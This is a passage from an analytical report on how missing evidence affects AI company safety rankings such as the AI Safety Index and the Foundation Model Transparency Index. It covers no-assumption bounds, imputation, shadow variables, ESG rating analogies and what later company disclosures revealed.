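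One way to check the one-point assumption is to treat each domain in turn as hidden and compare its grade with the company's average in the other five. With the letters converted to numbers, only 5 of the 54 domain grades differ from that average by more than a point. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta do much worse in Existential Safety than elsewhere, while Z.ai and Alibaba do much better in Current Harms. This gives the assumption some support, but the Future of Life Institute had evidence on all six domains, and a company's unpublished work may differ from its published work more than its published domains differ from each other.

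### Choosing a hidden share

The calculations above assume *h* is 0.3, but nobody can measure it, because it depends on judgments about which practices belong in a complete assessment and how much each one matters. The Future of Life Institute doesn't estimate how much its indicators miss.

A reader can still defend a range for the hidden share by starting from a list that someone else made for another purpose. Of the 50 practices in the 2023 expert survey, 14 have no indicator of their own in the Index, although eight of those have a near match. The hidden share depends on how much credit the reader gives the Index for these near matches and how the reader weights the practices. For each choice, the table gives the hidden share and the advantage on hidden practices that OpenAI would need over Anthropic to change their order in the ranking.

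| Way of counting | Hidden share | Advantage OpenAI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit for near matches | 12% | 2.79 |
| Half credit for near matches | 20% | 1.52 |
| No credit for near matches | 28% | 0.98 |
| No credit, with practices weighted by experts' agreement | 31% | 0.85 |
| No credit, with a tenth of the total weight reserved for safety culture | 35% | 0.71 |

A range of 12% to 35% is therefore reasonable for *h*, and 30% is towards its upper end. Without further assumptions, the order of Anthropic and OpenAI is undetermined throughout the range, because even 12% is above the 8.1% threshold above which their order could change. But how plausible a change is depends heavily on *h*. To overtake Anthropic at 12%, OpenAI would need to be nearly three grades better on hidden practices, which is hard to believe. At 35%, it would need to be better by about the difference between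 a C+ and a B.

Other readers could defend a higher figure. The experts rated how strongly they agreed that companies should follow each practice, not how much harm it prevents. Someone who thinks the theft of a powerful model is the greatest danger might give security alone a third of the weight. The list is also incomplete, and *h* is higher for a company with many blanks.

These choices affect the result, so a reader should make them before looking at the ranking and report both ends of the range. Otherwise they could easily pick 12% to protect a favorite company's lead, or 35% to undermine a rival's.

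### The objection that the bounds are too wide

Many statisticians have found no-assumption bounds too wide to be useful. In 1954, William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested calculating the largest possible error when people don't answer a survey. Manski recounts that Cochran later played down the idea because the resulting values were too large to be useful. Rubinstein and colleagues say that general bounds are often too wide when a lot of data is missing, as do Daly-Grafstein and Gustafson. A critic of the Index could fairly question the value of a method that settles four pairs out of 36.

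Manski replies that wide bounds accurately reflect how little can be learned from the data. Analysts can get a more precise answer by assuming that values are missing at random, but this assumption is rarely credible outside ideal experiments. Manski calls exact conclusions that rest on unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude". Researchers are tempted to draw such conclusions because colleagues reward strong findings and the public wants simple recommendations. People who disagree about the missing data can all accept the no-assumption bounds, then argue openly about which further assumptions to make.

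Manski also criticizes researchers who replace the question they care about with one they can answer precisely. He compares them to the drunk in an old joke who looks for a lost key under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Reporting an index of documented practice to two decimal places as a measure of safety is a similar substitution.

This is a strong argument against publishing a single score without a range, but a weaker one for stopping at the no-assumption bounds. Those bounds allow possibilities few people would take seriously, such as Mistral earning an A+ on every hidden practice and Anthropic an F. Manski treats the bounds as a starting point for adding credible assumptions.

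The bounds are also more useful for judging whether any company is good enough than for identifying the best one. At a hidden share of 35%, Anthropic would score 3.23, a B, even if all its hidden practices deserved an A+. Every other company's maximum is lower. Anthropic could reach an A- only if hidden practices carried more than 63% of the weight. So if the reviewers graded the visible practices correctly, good hidden practices can explain the lack of A grades only if the Index misses most of what matters.

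### Choosing between companies when the order is unknown

A customer may have to choose an AI supplier even when the ranking is undetermined. Manski accepts that nobody can then claim to have made the best choice, but suggests two rules for making a reasonable one. The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst possible result is best. The minimax-regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible shortfall against the alternative is smallest.

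For companies A and B, both rules favor A. A's lowest possible score is 1.8, compared with 1.2 for B. Someone who picks A could lose at most 1.0 point (if A deserves 1.8 and B deserves 2.8), while someone who picks B could lose up to 2.2. When two companies have the same hidden share, both rules favor the one with the higher visible score. The published leader can therefore be a sensible choice even if nobody knows that it is better.

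The two rules can lead to different choices when one company has more blanks than another. The company with four blanks has a full score between 1.8 and 3.52, while a rival with evidence on all ten indicators might score 2.0. Under the maximin rule, a reader would choose the rival, because 2.0 is higher than 1.8. Under the minimax-regret rule, a reader would choose the company with the blanks, because that choice could fall short of the alternative by at most 0.2 points, while choosing the rival could fall short by 1.52. Maximin leads to the same choice as scoring blanks zero, and it suits the same cautious readers.

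A customer can also limit the loss by splitting its business between suppliers. Manski shows that a health planner who can't tell which of two treatments is better can reduce the largest possible regret by giving each treatment to some of the patients. Applied to A and B, his formula would give B about 31% of the customer's business. Splitting makes sense if the harm from a bad supplier grows in proportion to how much the customer uses it, but much less sense for a danger such as the theft of a powerful model, because a failure at either supplier could be enough to cause a disaster.

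Large customers and regulators may be able to ask for the missing evidence. If an auditor checked how well Anthropic and OpenAI protect their model weights, and that protection counted for a tenth of the total score, each company's no-assumption range would shrink by 0.43 points, slightly more than the 0.38 points that now separate the two companies.

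## Estimating the missing values, and the dispute over doing so

Without an auditor's evidence, graders can still estimate the quality of a company's hidden practices from other data, a method called imputation. It gives readers one score instead of a wide range, but the score's accuracy depends on whether the hidden practices follow the same pattern as the data behind the estimate.

### Peer averages and regression

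The simplest way to estimate a missing score is to average the scores of similar companies, but graders have to judge which companies are similar, because the scores don't show this. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, had no result on HELM Safety. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models scored 0.96 and 0.97, so graders who treated those two companies as Meta's peers would estimate 0.965. If they added Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek, whose models scored 0.98, 0.81 and 0.80, the estimate would fall to 0.90.

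Regression uses more of the record. Graders find how an indicator relates to others among companies with values for all of them, then use that relationship to predict the missing value. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says there is no definitive answer to which method is best. It suggests hiding some known values, estimating them in several ways and seeing which estimates come closest.

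The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index has enough grades for a small test of this kind. The table shows the results of hiding each company's Current Harms grade in turn and estimating it from the other eight companies, first by taking their average and then by regression on the Risk Assessment grade.

| Company | Actual grade | Average of the other eight | Regression estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.7 | 1.10 | 1.67 |
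| OpenAI | 2.0 | 1.19 | 1.97 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 | 1.19 | 1.97 |
| Meta | 0.7 | 1.35 | 1.55 |
| Z.ai | 1.7 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 1.7 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| xAI | 0 | 1.44 | 1.28 |
| DeepSeek | 0.7 | 1.35 | 0.76 |
| Mistral | 0 | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| Average error | | 0.93 | 0.74 |

Regression is somewhat more accurate, but its predictions are still off by about three-quarters of a letter grade on average. They are almost exactly right for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. For Z.ai and Alibaba, it predicts an F, but the reviewers gave both a C-.

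More data doesn't always make missing values much easier to estimate. In *Denoising ESG*, Caprioli, Foschi and colleagues (2024) tested several estimation methods at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, which scores companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance using 155 indicators. They removed 30% of the known values for a sample of 505 companies and tried to recover them. Only three methods beat filling each gap with the indicator's average, and only slightly. A neural network designed to repair corrupted data did worse than using the average.

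Adding more predictors would make the estimates for AI companies even less reliable. A regression with seven predictors and an intercept will generally fit the grades of eight companies perfectly, whatever those grades are, but its estimate for the ninth company could be almost anything. The AI Safety Index has about four times as many indicators as companies. The OECD handbook advises against analyzing many indicators together when the sample is small by comparison.

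Hiding known values to see whether a method can recover them also tests the method only on values that somebody was able to find. If companies withhold their worst results, a method could pass this test and still overrate every company that didn't disclose its results.

### Drawing several estimates instead of one

Graders who fill in a missing value with a single number tend to forget that it was a guess. Multiple imputation, which Donald Rubin developed, keeps the uncertainty visible. Analysts draw several plausible values for each gap from a statistical model, redrawing the model's coefficients each time because those are estimates too. They then calculate the score for each completed dataset, average the scores, and measure how much they vary.

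Rubin's rule gives the variance of the final estimate:

total variance = *W* + (1 + 1/*m*)*B*

Here *m* is the number of completed datasets. *W* is the variance each score would have even if its dataset were truly complete, averaged over the datasets, and *B* is the variance of the scores across datasets. The 1/*m* accounts for the limited number of draws.

Company B from the earlier example has a visible average of 2.0 and a hidden share of 0.4. A model might produce five draws for the company's hidden average.

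| Hidden average drawn | Full score (1.2 + 0.4 × hidden average) |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.84 |
| 1.8 | 1.92 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 2.2 | 2.08 |
| 2.4 | 2.16 |

The mean is 2.00 and the variance between the five scores is 0.016. If graders scored the visible practices without error, *W* is zero and the total variance is 1.2 × 0.016 = 0.0192. The standard deviation is about 0.14, all of it from imputation.

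Real graders make errors, so *W* wouldn't be zero. If disagreement between reviewers gave B's score a standard error of 0.1, the total standard deviation would rise to 0.17. Outsiders can't calculate *W* for the AI Safety Index because the Future of Life Institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential.

With only five draws, the standard formula gives a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.38 for B's score. In the earlier example, B's true hidden average was 3.0, which made its full score 2.4, just outside the interval. Hundreds of draws with the same spread would narrow the interval to about 1.75 to 2.25, leaving the true score further outside it. Every draw comes from a model based on the assumption that B's hidden practices are about as good as its visible ones, so extra draws make the estimate more precise without correcting its bias.

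The mistake is worse when graders compare companies. Suppose the same model gives Company A draws centered on its visible average of 3.0, with the same spread. A then leads by 1.0 point, about five times the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores. A statistician who trusted the model would be almost certain that A is ahead, although B is really ahead, 2.4 to 2.2.

### When the model of disclosure is wrong

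Carbon emissions provide some of the best evidence on this problem, because many companies don't report them and some start reporting them later. In *Navigating the corporate disclosure gap*, Olesiewicz, Kooroshy and Greven (2021) simulated companies whose emissions they knew, then deleted some of the figures under different rules. They checked how often intervals meant to contain the truth 95% of the time did. The table gives the results for their noisiest simulations.

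| Why the figures are missing | Single regression | Standard multiple imputation | Multiple imputation with a disclosure model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, given the observed data | 72% | 95% | 95% |
| Weakly related to hidden emissions | 68% | 92% | 95% |
| Strongly related to hidden emissions | 54% | 82% | 96% |
| Disclosure depends directly on emissions | 45% | 74% | 92% |

Single regression gave overconfident intervals throughout. Standard multiple imputation worked as intended when the figures were missing at random, but in the last row the true value fell outside about a quarter of its intervals instead of one in twenty. An analyst couldn't detect this from the method's formula, because the between-dataset variance measures only how much draws from one model differ.

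The method in the last column adds a second equation for each company's decision to disclose, and lets unexplained differences in emissions be correlated with unexplained differences in disclosure. The economist James Heckman proposed this approach in the 1970s. The method did well in the second and third rows partly because Olesiewicz and colleagues generated those gaps with the same kind of model. It works best with a variable that affects disclosure but not emissions, and such a variable is often hard to find.

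Olesiewicz and colleagues then tried the methods on 2018 data for 6,547 companies, only 39% of which had reported their direct emissions. The next year, 423 of the companies that hadn't reported did so for the first time. Intervals from single regression contained 70% of the newly reported figures, and those from different forms of multiple imputation contained between 84% and 97%.

Multiple imputation produced intervals that reflected the uncertainty more accurately, but it didn't make the estimates themselves more accurate. Single regression and most of the multiple-imputation methods had the same typical error, a factor of about six. The more accurate intervals were also very wide. With standard multiple imputation, the top of an average interval was more than 400 times the bottom.

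Regression still beat a cruder method that data providers commonly use, which fills each gap with the median for the company's industry and was typically off by a factor of about 15. So estimates can be useful when thousands of companies have disclosed the same quantity. But the 423 companies had all just decided to report, and may differ from the thousands that still did not report.

### Indicators with no data at all

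All these methods need evidence on the indicator from some companies, and a dropped indicator has none. Graders then have no peer average to use and cannot estimate how the practice relates to anything else. For example, they cannot estimate how strongly external testing or whistleblowing practices correlate with spending on protecting model weights unless somebody has observed that spending at several companies.

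A few reported values may not help estimate the missing ones. Only two companies told the Future of Life Institute in 2024 how many cybersecurity specialists they had. A straight line can pass through any two points, so a regression on those answers would appear to have no error.

Graders can use a proxy, a related measure that stands in for the one they want. The OECD handbook gives the example of counting employees who have access to computers when nobody knows how many use them. The Future of Life Institute does something similar when it looks at how companies assess their models' cybersecurity risks instead of how they protect their weights. The handbook recommends checking a proxy's accuracy against the real measure as far as the data permit, but graders have no data on a dropped indicator to check the proxy against.

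Another outside source is expert judgment, which Jiang and Ding mention as a way to narrow bounds on missing data. Suppose three security experts put Company B's hidden average at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.2. Its full score would then be 1.80, 2.20 or 2.48. Publishing all three scores would be more informative than publishing their mean of 2.16, because readers could see how much the experts disagreed.

Experts who estimate missing values can easily count the visible evidence twice. Someone who has read Company A's excellent test reports may assume that its security is excellent too, and the people who know what its security is actually like probably work there or have signed agreements not to discuss it. The 2023 survey of 51 specialists doesn't provide the missing values, since its questions were about what companies should do, not what each one does. Graders could ask experts to explain the basis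 for their estimates and discard those based only on reputation, although few estimates might remain.

### Shadow variables

Shadow variables, which track a hidden practice without otherwise affecting whether a company discloses it, can recover some of the missing information. In the earlier notation, with *Y* for the quality of the practice, *X* for everything else on record and *R* = 1 if graders have evidence, a shadow variable *Z* must be related to *Y* given *X*, and must satisfy:

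P(*R* = 1 | *X*, *Y*, *Z*) = P(*R* = 1 | *X*, *Y*)

In the earlier example, 40 of the 100 companies publish evidence (30 strong, 10 weak) and 60 are silent. If the practice were security, researchers could scan every company's public-facing servers for known flaws. In this hypothetical scan, 24 of the 30 strong companies pass (80%), as do 3 of the 10 weak ones (30%) and 27 of the 60 silent ones (45%).

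If strong companies pass equally often whether or not they publish, and so do weak ones, the fraction *s* of silent companies that are strong must satisfy:

0.8*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*) = 0.45

This gives *s* = 0.3, so 48 of the 100 companies are strong. Without the scan, the number could have been anywhere from 30 to 90, and assuming the data were missing at random would have given 75.

The estimate assumes that strong companies pass at the same rate whether or not they publish, which the scan alone can't test. Companies that care about publicity may both publish more and take better care of the servers that outsiders can see. If strong but silent companies passed only 60% of the time, *s* would be 0.5 and 60 companies would be strong. The estimate is also unstable with small samples, and nine AI companies are far too few. If 4 of the 10 weak publishers had passed instead of 3, it would have dropped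 from 48 strong companies to about 38.

The calculation above works only because strong and weak companies pass the scan at different rates. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) shows how to use weaker signals. A signal that can't distinguish the possible values well enough to give an exact answer may still narrow the bounds by ruling some answers out.

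Chen and colleagues tested the idea on customer-service conversations, where whether a customer leaves a rating often depends on what that rating would be. They used a language model to estimate from each conversation how satisfied the customer seemed. In experiments that combined real conversations with partly simulated data, using these estimates as weak shadow variables narrowed the range of possible average ratings by about 89% compared with having no such information.

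It would be hard to repeat this for AI companies. A service platform keeps the whole conversation whether or not the customer leaves a rating, but outsiders mostly see documents that a company chose to publish. A language model's judgment of those documents would probably depend on how open the company is, which a shadow variable must not do. A shadow variable would not help estimate a dropped indicator either. The 80% and 30% in the example came from companies that had published evidence, and with no such companies the bounds would cover the whole scale.

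### Estimates in an audit of ten AI models

Public audits of AI already contain estimated values. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, used public evidence to compare ten language models on seven indicators. They present the audit as an illustration of how to report such evidence, not as a ranking. Their table of scores marks 13 of its 70 basic cells as estimated. But a second table, on where the values came from, labels 27 cells "estimated" and another five "mixed", meaning the score combines reported and estimated parts.

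| Indicator | Marked as estimated in the score table | Labeled "estimated" in the source table | Labeled "mixed" in the source table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Resistance to a single attack | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Resistance to 100 attacks | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Sycophancy (flattering or deferring to users) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Privacy | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Transparency | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Auditability | 0 | 7 | 0 |
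| Total | 13 | 27 | 5 |

Ulurmak and Kurban say the two sets of labels are distinct, since a composite can mix reported and estimated components. That explains the capability scores, which are marked in one table and labeled "mixed" in the other, but not the 19 cells that are labeled estimated in the source table and unmarked in the score table. Eleven of these are for transparency and auditability, which Ulurmak and Kurban scored with their own rubric. Perhaps they regarded a low rubric score based on missing documents as a judgment rather than an estimate. Seven others are for resistance to 100 attacks, where that explanation seems less likely.

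Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 account for 11 of the 13 cells marked as estimates. In the source table, Grok 4 has no fully reported value on any indicator, while Claude Opus 4.5 has reported values on all seven. Comparing those two models therefore largely means comparing published results with estimates.

The clustering affects the audit's observation that some models with freely available weights resisted 100 attacks better than all four closed models. Llama 4 (0.52) and Mistral Large 3 (0.48) did so, but the source table labels both values as estimated. Only Claude Opus 4.5 (0.37) and DeepSeek V3.2 (0.15) have reported values on this indicator.

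Estimating resistance to 100 attacks from resistance to one is especially risky. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. But real attempts may be near-copies that fail together, or may improve as the attacker learns. Ulurmak and Kurban themselves warn against extrapolating without stating these details. Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model in the audit with reported values for both one attack and 100, so the panel provides only one case for estimating how the two relate.

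The marks can also disappear when scores are combined. The audit averages four indicators into a figure called Core Safety. Grok 4's figure has a mark. DeepSeek's and Qwen's don't, although each includes two inputs that the same table marks as estimated. Someone who copied only the combined figures would not know that DeepSeek's and Qwen's were partly estimated.

Ulurmak and Kurban recommend checking how much the estimates affect the results, including by multiple imputation, but they don't report such a check because it would need the unrounded data. For a set of ten models, they prefer measuring the missing values directly and using explicit scenarios for them. Graders of companies' internal practices can seldom measure the missing values directly.

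### How sustainability raters fill gaps

Sustainability ratings have the same problem on a much larger scale. Investors want scores for every company they might buy, but companies disclose different things, so rating firms estimate the missing values. *Four Things No One Will Tell You About ESG* (Sakis Kotsantonis and George Serafeim, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes how different models gave different estimates of staff turnover at the same airline, and argues that such modelling choices produce large disagreements between raters. Caprioli and colleagues cite a study of six rating agencies in which differences in measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, although estimating missing values is only one part of measurement.

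Caprioli and colleagues also tried replacing the bank's single scores with ranges. They filled the gaps in the data 50 times and calculated every company's score each time. One company lacked 27% of its data, and its range of possible governance scores overlapped so much with those of two others that the bank couldn't tell the three apart. Single estimates would have hidden this overlap.

Their 95% intervals contained the true overall score about 90% to 92% of the time in a test, close to the intended 95%. But the test used artificial data in which the chance of a value being missing depended on a company's other recorded values. Caprioli and colleagues suspect that, in practice, some companies withhold figures that are worse than the industry benchmark. The test didn't measure how well the intervals work in that case, and the carbon simulations suggest they could do much worse.

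### Whether to publish an estimate

Supporters of imputation argue that graders should state and test their assumptions about missing data, since they can't avoid making them. Even skipping a blank amounts to filling it with an average. The OECD handbook says the makers of an index should produce a complete dataset, a measure of how reliable each estimated value is, and an explanation of the method. It also warns that an index may encourage bad policy if it ignores aspects of performance that are hard to measure. Even a rough estimate of weight security would at least remind readers that it matters.

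The handbook quotes Arthur Dempster and Donald Rubin, who called imputation "both seductive and dangerous" because it lets people believe their data are complete. It also acknowledges that modeling data that are missing not at random may require ad hoc assumptions that influence the whole result.

Opponents object that an estimate invents a fact about a named company. Two companies with the same public record would get the same estimated security grade even if one had excellent security and the other had almost none. The more secure company could disprove its grade only by disclosing what it had good reason to keep secret. City AM's *Estimated ESG Data Is A Problem* accuses some large rating firms of padding their systems with estimates and averages to sell wider coverage. It reports a survey in which over half of large investors said the main obstacle to sustainable investing was concern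 about data availability and the use of estimates.

An estimate made from visible practices also does little to correct the bias from measuring only the observable. Suppose graders estimate every company's hidden average *H* from its visible average *V* with the same line, *H* = *a* + *bV*. The full score is then:

(1 − *h*)*V* + *h*(*a* + *bV*) = *ha* + (1 − *h* + *hb*)*V*

If the line slopes upward and every company has the same hidden share, the estimates can't change the order of the companies. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, Company A would score 2.8 and Company B 2.0, so A would still lead, although B is better. A regression on several indicators could change the order, but only by giving some visible practices more weight than others. Graders need new evidence about B to learn that its security is better than its paperwork suggests.

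Peer averages can also reward silence. Suppose five companies deserve grades of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and graders give any silent company the average of those that publish. If all five publish, the average is 2, so the two weakest do better by going silent. The average of the other three is 3, so the company that deserves a 2 stops publishing too. The average rises to 3.5, and the company that deserves a 3 also stops. Only the best company still publishes, and all five receive a 4. This is the reverse of Milgrom's argument, in which suspicious readers push companies to disclose.

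Graders could reduce this incentive by choosing a pessimistic estimate. Olesiewicz and colleagues cite a recommendation to build such a precautionary principle into estimates of carbon emissions. For Company B, graders might publish 1.62, the bottom of its 95% interval, instead of 2.00. B would then gain by revealing its good security. But a company whose true score was below its pessimistic estimate would still gain by saying nothing, and only scoring every blank as zero eliminates that advantage.

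The objection about false precision has the best evidence. Single regression badly understated the uncertainty in its estimates of carbon emissions, even with data from thousands of companies and a standard definition of emissions. Safety graders have only nine companies and no agreed unit for most practices, so they have less reason to trust an estimate and fewer chances to catch its errors.

Both sides could accept clearer labels. Kotsantonis and Serafeim want raters to distinguish actual data from data they infer. *Environmental, Social, Governance scores and the Missing pillar* proposes adding a fourth pillar for information a company hasn't published, and reports that the new scores were more strongly related to companies' risk. The equivalent in an AI assessment is the entry described earlier, a score followed by the number of undocumented indicators.

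Graders can also use estimates without publishing them as facts. The auditors of WIPO's innovation index do this by filling gaps only in simulations. This approach would suit gaps in indicators that most companies have disclosed. For a dropped indicator such as weight security, graders would have to get the simulated values from experts, and should publish the experts' reasoning along with the ranges.

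## What changed when hidden practices came to light

Graders can check their guesses about a hidden practice only if someone later discloses it. Since 2023, companies have released some information at graders' request, journalists have published documents that companies kept private, and several governments have begun to require reports. A few of these disclosures show how much information was missing, and sometimes whether the hidden practice was better or worse than the public record suggested.

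### Asking companies for unpublished information

The best-measured case is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers of foundation models (large AI models that can serve many purposes) on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. For the first edition, in October 2023, its researchers searched for public documents themselves. For the second, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (May 2024), Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues kept the same indicators but asked companies to report on all 100, then published the reports.

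| Edition | Companies | Source of the evidence | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports filed by the companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports filed by 7 companies, public documents for 6 | 40.69 | 95 |

The average rose by 21 points between the first two editions. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which added 14.2 points to the 2024 average. Without it, that average would have been about 44, so the new information accounts for roughly two-thirds of the rise. The change in the list of companies explains little, because the eight companies in both editions gained 19 points on average.

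These figures give a rough idea of how often a blank hides something. On the public record alone, the 14 companies would have missed about 56 points each, and they filled 14 of those when asked:

14.2 / (100 − 43.7) = 0.25

About a quarter of the missing points were therefore available on request. Companies probably had information for a larger share of the blanks, since some told the researchers they had an answer but preferred not to publish it. Others didn't have the information, or would have had to get it from a supplier. The figure also covers only companies that agreed to take part, and five of the 19 the researchers approached did not.

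The new information also changed the ranking. The developer AI21 Labs was among the three lowest scorers in 2023, with 25 points. It gained 50 points in 2024 and finished in the top three, while OpenAI gained one point. New information made up about half of AI21 Labs' 2024 score, as it did for Aleph Alpha and Writer. The 2023 score was therefore a poor guide to how much AI21 Labs could disclose about its models.

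None of this shows that the companies' practices were good. Bommasani and colleagues write that "transparency does not equate to responsibility," and a company can earn a point for an unflattering answer. Writer disclosed that training its model had emitted the equivalent of 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and it would have earned the same point for 207,000 tonnes. OpenAI's one new disclosure was that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting text written by its models because the tool was inaccurate, which left it unable to detect text from GPT-4.

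The reports reduced the hidden share, *h*, but someone would still have to grade the new information.

### When fewer companies filed reports

In December 2025, the researchers announced a fall in the average score under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025). For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had also changed the indicators. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were completely new, and several of the others were stricter. The researchers approached 23 companies. Seven filed reports, and the researchers prepared reports for another six: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

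Some of the decline was real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, but neither company repeated the disclosure in 2025. OpenAI still had a source of computing power, but it lost the point because it stopped naming that source. A score can therefore fall because a company stops disclosing a practice, even if the practice continues.

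The seven companies that filed reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations: filing a report reveals information that outsiders can't find, and companies willing to file may be more open anyway. To separate the two, they looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only with something already public, such as downloadable model weights or a log of changes to the model. Filing a report can't help much with these, but companies that filed still scored 4.6 out of 6, compared with 3.5 for those that didn't.

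So the companies that filed were about 1.3 times as open where filing made no difference, and their overall scores were 2.2 times as high. Greater openness probably explains some of the gap but not all of it. Six indicators are a thin basis for this, though, and IBM's score of 95 pulls up the average of those that filed. Anthropic filed no report and scored 46, more than Amazon, Google, Meta or OpenAI, which all did. (It did correspond with the researchers once it had seen its first score.)

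Comparing the same companies' scores before and after they replied avoids most of these problems. Wan and colleagues sent every company its initial score and invited a response. On average, companies corrected, clarified or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by 9.71 points. The models and indicators stayed the same, so different indicators can't explain the increase. But some of it came from clearer wording, and the researchers made a few changes to apply their standards more consistently.

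Some of the missing evidence had been public all along. For the six companies that didn't file, Wan and colleagues also ran an AI agent that searched the same kinds of sources as the human team. Although the humans had spent weeks searching, the agent found more relevant information on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators per company, while the humans found more on 8. The agent also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts had to check everything it found.

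By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies in the study of the White House commitments had published nothing about the security of their model weights. In the 2025 edition of the Index, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of 13 companies disclosed how they protect their weights from theft, and they attribute this partly to new disclosures that some companies made for the Index. The figures aren't directly comparable, because only six companies were in both studies and the two teams used different standards. Companies may also have introduced new protections in the meantime. Still, it seems likely that some companies that scored zero in the earlier study were already protecting their weights but hadn't said so publicly.

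Anthropic and Google both earned the point for weight security, although they had cited security as a reason for not answering other questions. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies can disclose this much with little or no loss of security. But a description of security measures doesn't show whether those measures would stop a capable thief, so graders still can't rank the eight companies on how well they protect their weights.

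### Survey answers and Safety Index scores

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index comes closer to grading practice itself. Two companies that had ignored its survey in the summer of 2025 answered the same questions that winter. To show whether their scores improved, the table gives each company's score in three editions and whether it answered the survey.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
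|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (no answer) | 2.67 (answered) | 2.66 (answered) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (no answer) | 2.08 (answered) | 2.01 (answered) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (answered) | 2.31 (answered) | 2.28 (answered) |
| xAI | 1.23 (answered) | 1.17 (answered) | 0.65 (no answer) |
| Z.ai | 0.62 (answered) | 1.12 (answered) | 0.88 (answered) |
| Meta | 1.06 (no answer) | 1.10 (no answer) | 1.32 (answered) |
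| DeepSeek | 0.37 (no answer) | 1.02 (no answer) | 0.47 (no answer) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 (no answer) | 0.87 (no answer) |

Between the two 2025 editions, Anthropic gained 0.03 points and Google DeepMind gained 0.32, an average of 0.18. The five companies whose response didn't change gained 0.27 on average. DeepSeek gained the most, 0.65, without answering the survey in either edition. These figures show no clear benefit from answering.

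However, the comparison is fragile. Winter 2025 was the first edition in which the Institute gave reviewers a structured explanation of Chinese regulation, and the two companies that gained the most, DeepSeek and Z.ai, are Chinese. Without them, the companies whose response didn't change gained only 0.06 on average, and the new respondents look better by comparison. The panel had also grown from six reviewers to eight, the Institute had replaced some indicators, and the companies had released new models and policies.

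In the next edition, score changes only partly matched changes in whether companies answered the survey. Meta was the only company to answer for the first time and the only one whose score rose. xAI was the only one to stop answering, and its score fell by 0.52, but DeepSeek's fell by 0.55 without any change in its response. The two companies' grades also fell similarly in two of the domains where survey answers matter most. In Governance & Accountability, both dropped from a D to an F. In Information Sharing, xAI dropped from a C to a D and DeepSeek from a C- to a D-. Whatever lowered DeepSeek's grades may have lowered xAI's as well.

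Meta's largest gain was in Information Sharing, where its grade rose from a D- to a D+. Taking part in the survey is an indicator in that domain, so Meta may have gained a little just for replying. Meta had also replaced its flagship model with one that several outside organizations had tested. With eight companies and many changes at once, nobody can isolate the survey's effect.

A small effect on scores is also what one would expect if the answers contained a mixture of good and bad news.

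### What the answers contained

Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), the Institute's press release for the winter edition, described the survey answers as "critical new information" and stated that five companies had taken part for the first time. But only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new, as the other three had answered that summer.

The most informative answers were probably about external testing. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all acknowledged restricting what outside testers can publish before a model's release. Google DeepMind also said it pays its testers. Z.ai was the only company that let testers publish their results without censorship, and it arranged outside testing before using a model widely within the company.

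OpenAI's published grade in Risk Assessment was a B and Z.ai's was a D+, yet Z.ai gave its testers more freedom to publish. This is a small case in which two companies' order on a less visible practice was the reverse of their order on the domain as a whole. It mattered little in the end, because by the summer of 2026 Z.ai was telling the Institute that it had commissioned no external testing and so had no testers to use that freedom.

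Google DeepMind's openness about paying testers led to criticism. The Institute recommended that the company make sure it doesn't select and pay its own evaluators. The advice is sensible, but a company that had kept quiet about the same arrangement wouldn't have received it.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also shared details of their whistleblowing policies, and the Future of Life Institute credited both with improved governance as a result. Anthropic promised to publish its policy soon and had done so by the next edition. That may be the survey's most useful result, since anyone can read a published policy and compare it with OpenAI's.

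### Disclosures and leaks

Individual disclosures have made companies' safety practices look better in some cases and worse in others. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with a technical paper that contained no real safety evaluation. In September, the journal *Nature* published a revised version with details about safety that DeepSeek had added in response to peer reviewers. DeepSeek had tested R1 on public and in-house safety benchmarks, in many languages and against jailbreaks. It judged the model's own safety to be moderate, about the same as that of a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better when R1 was combined with a separate system that filtered risky conversations.

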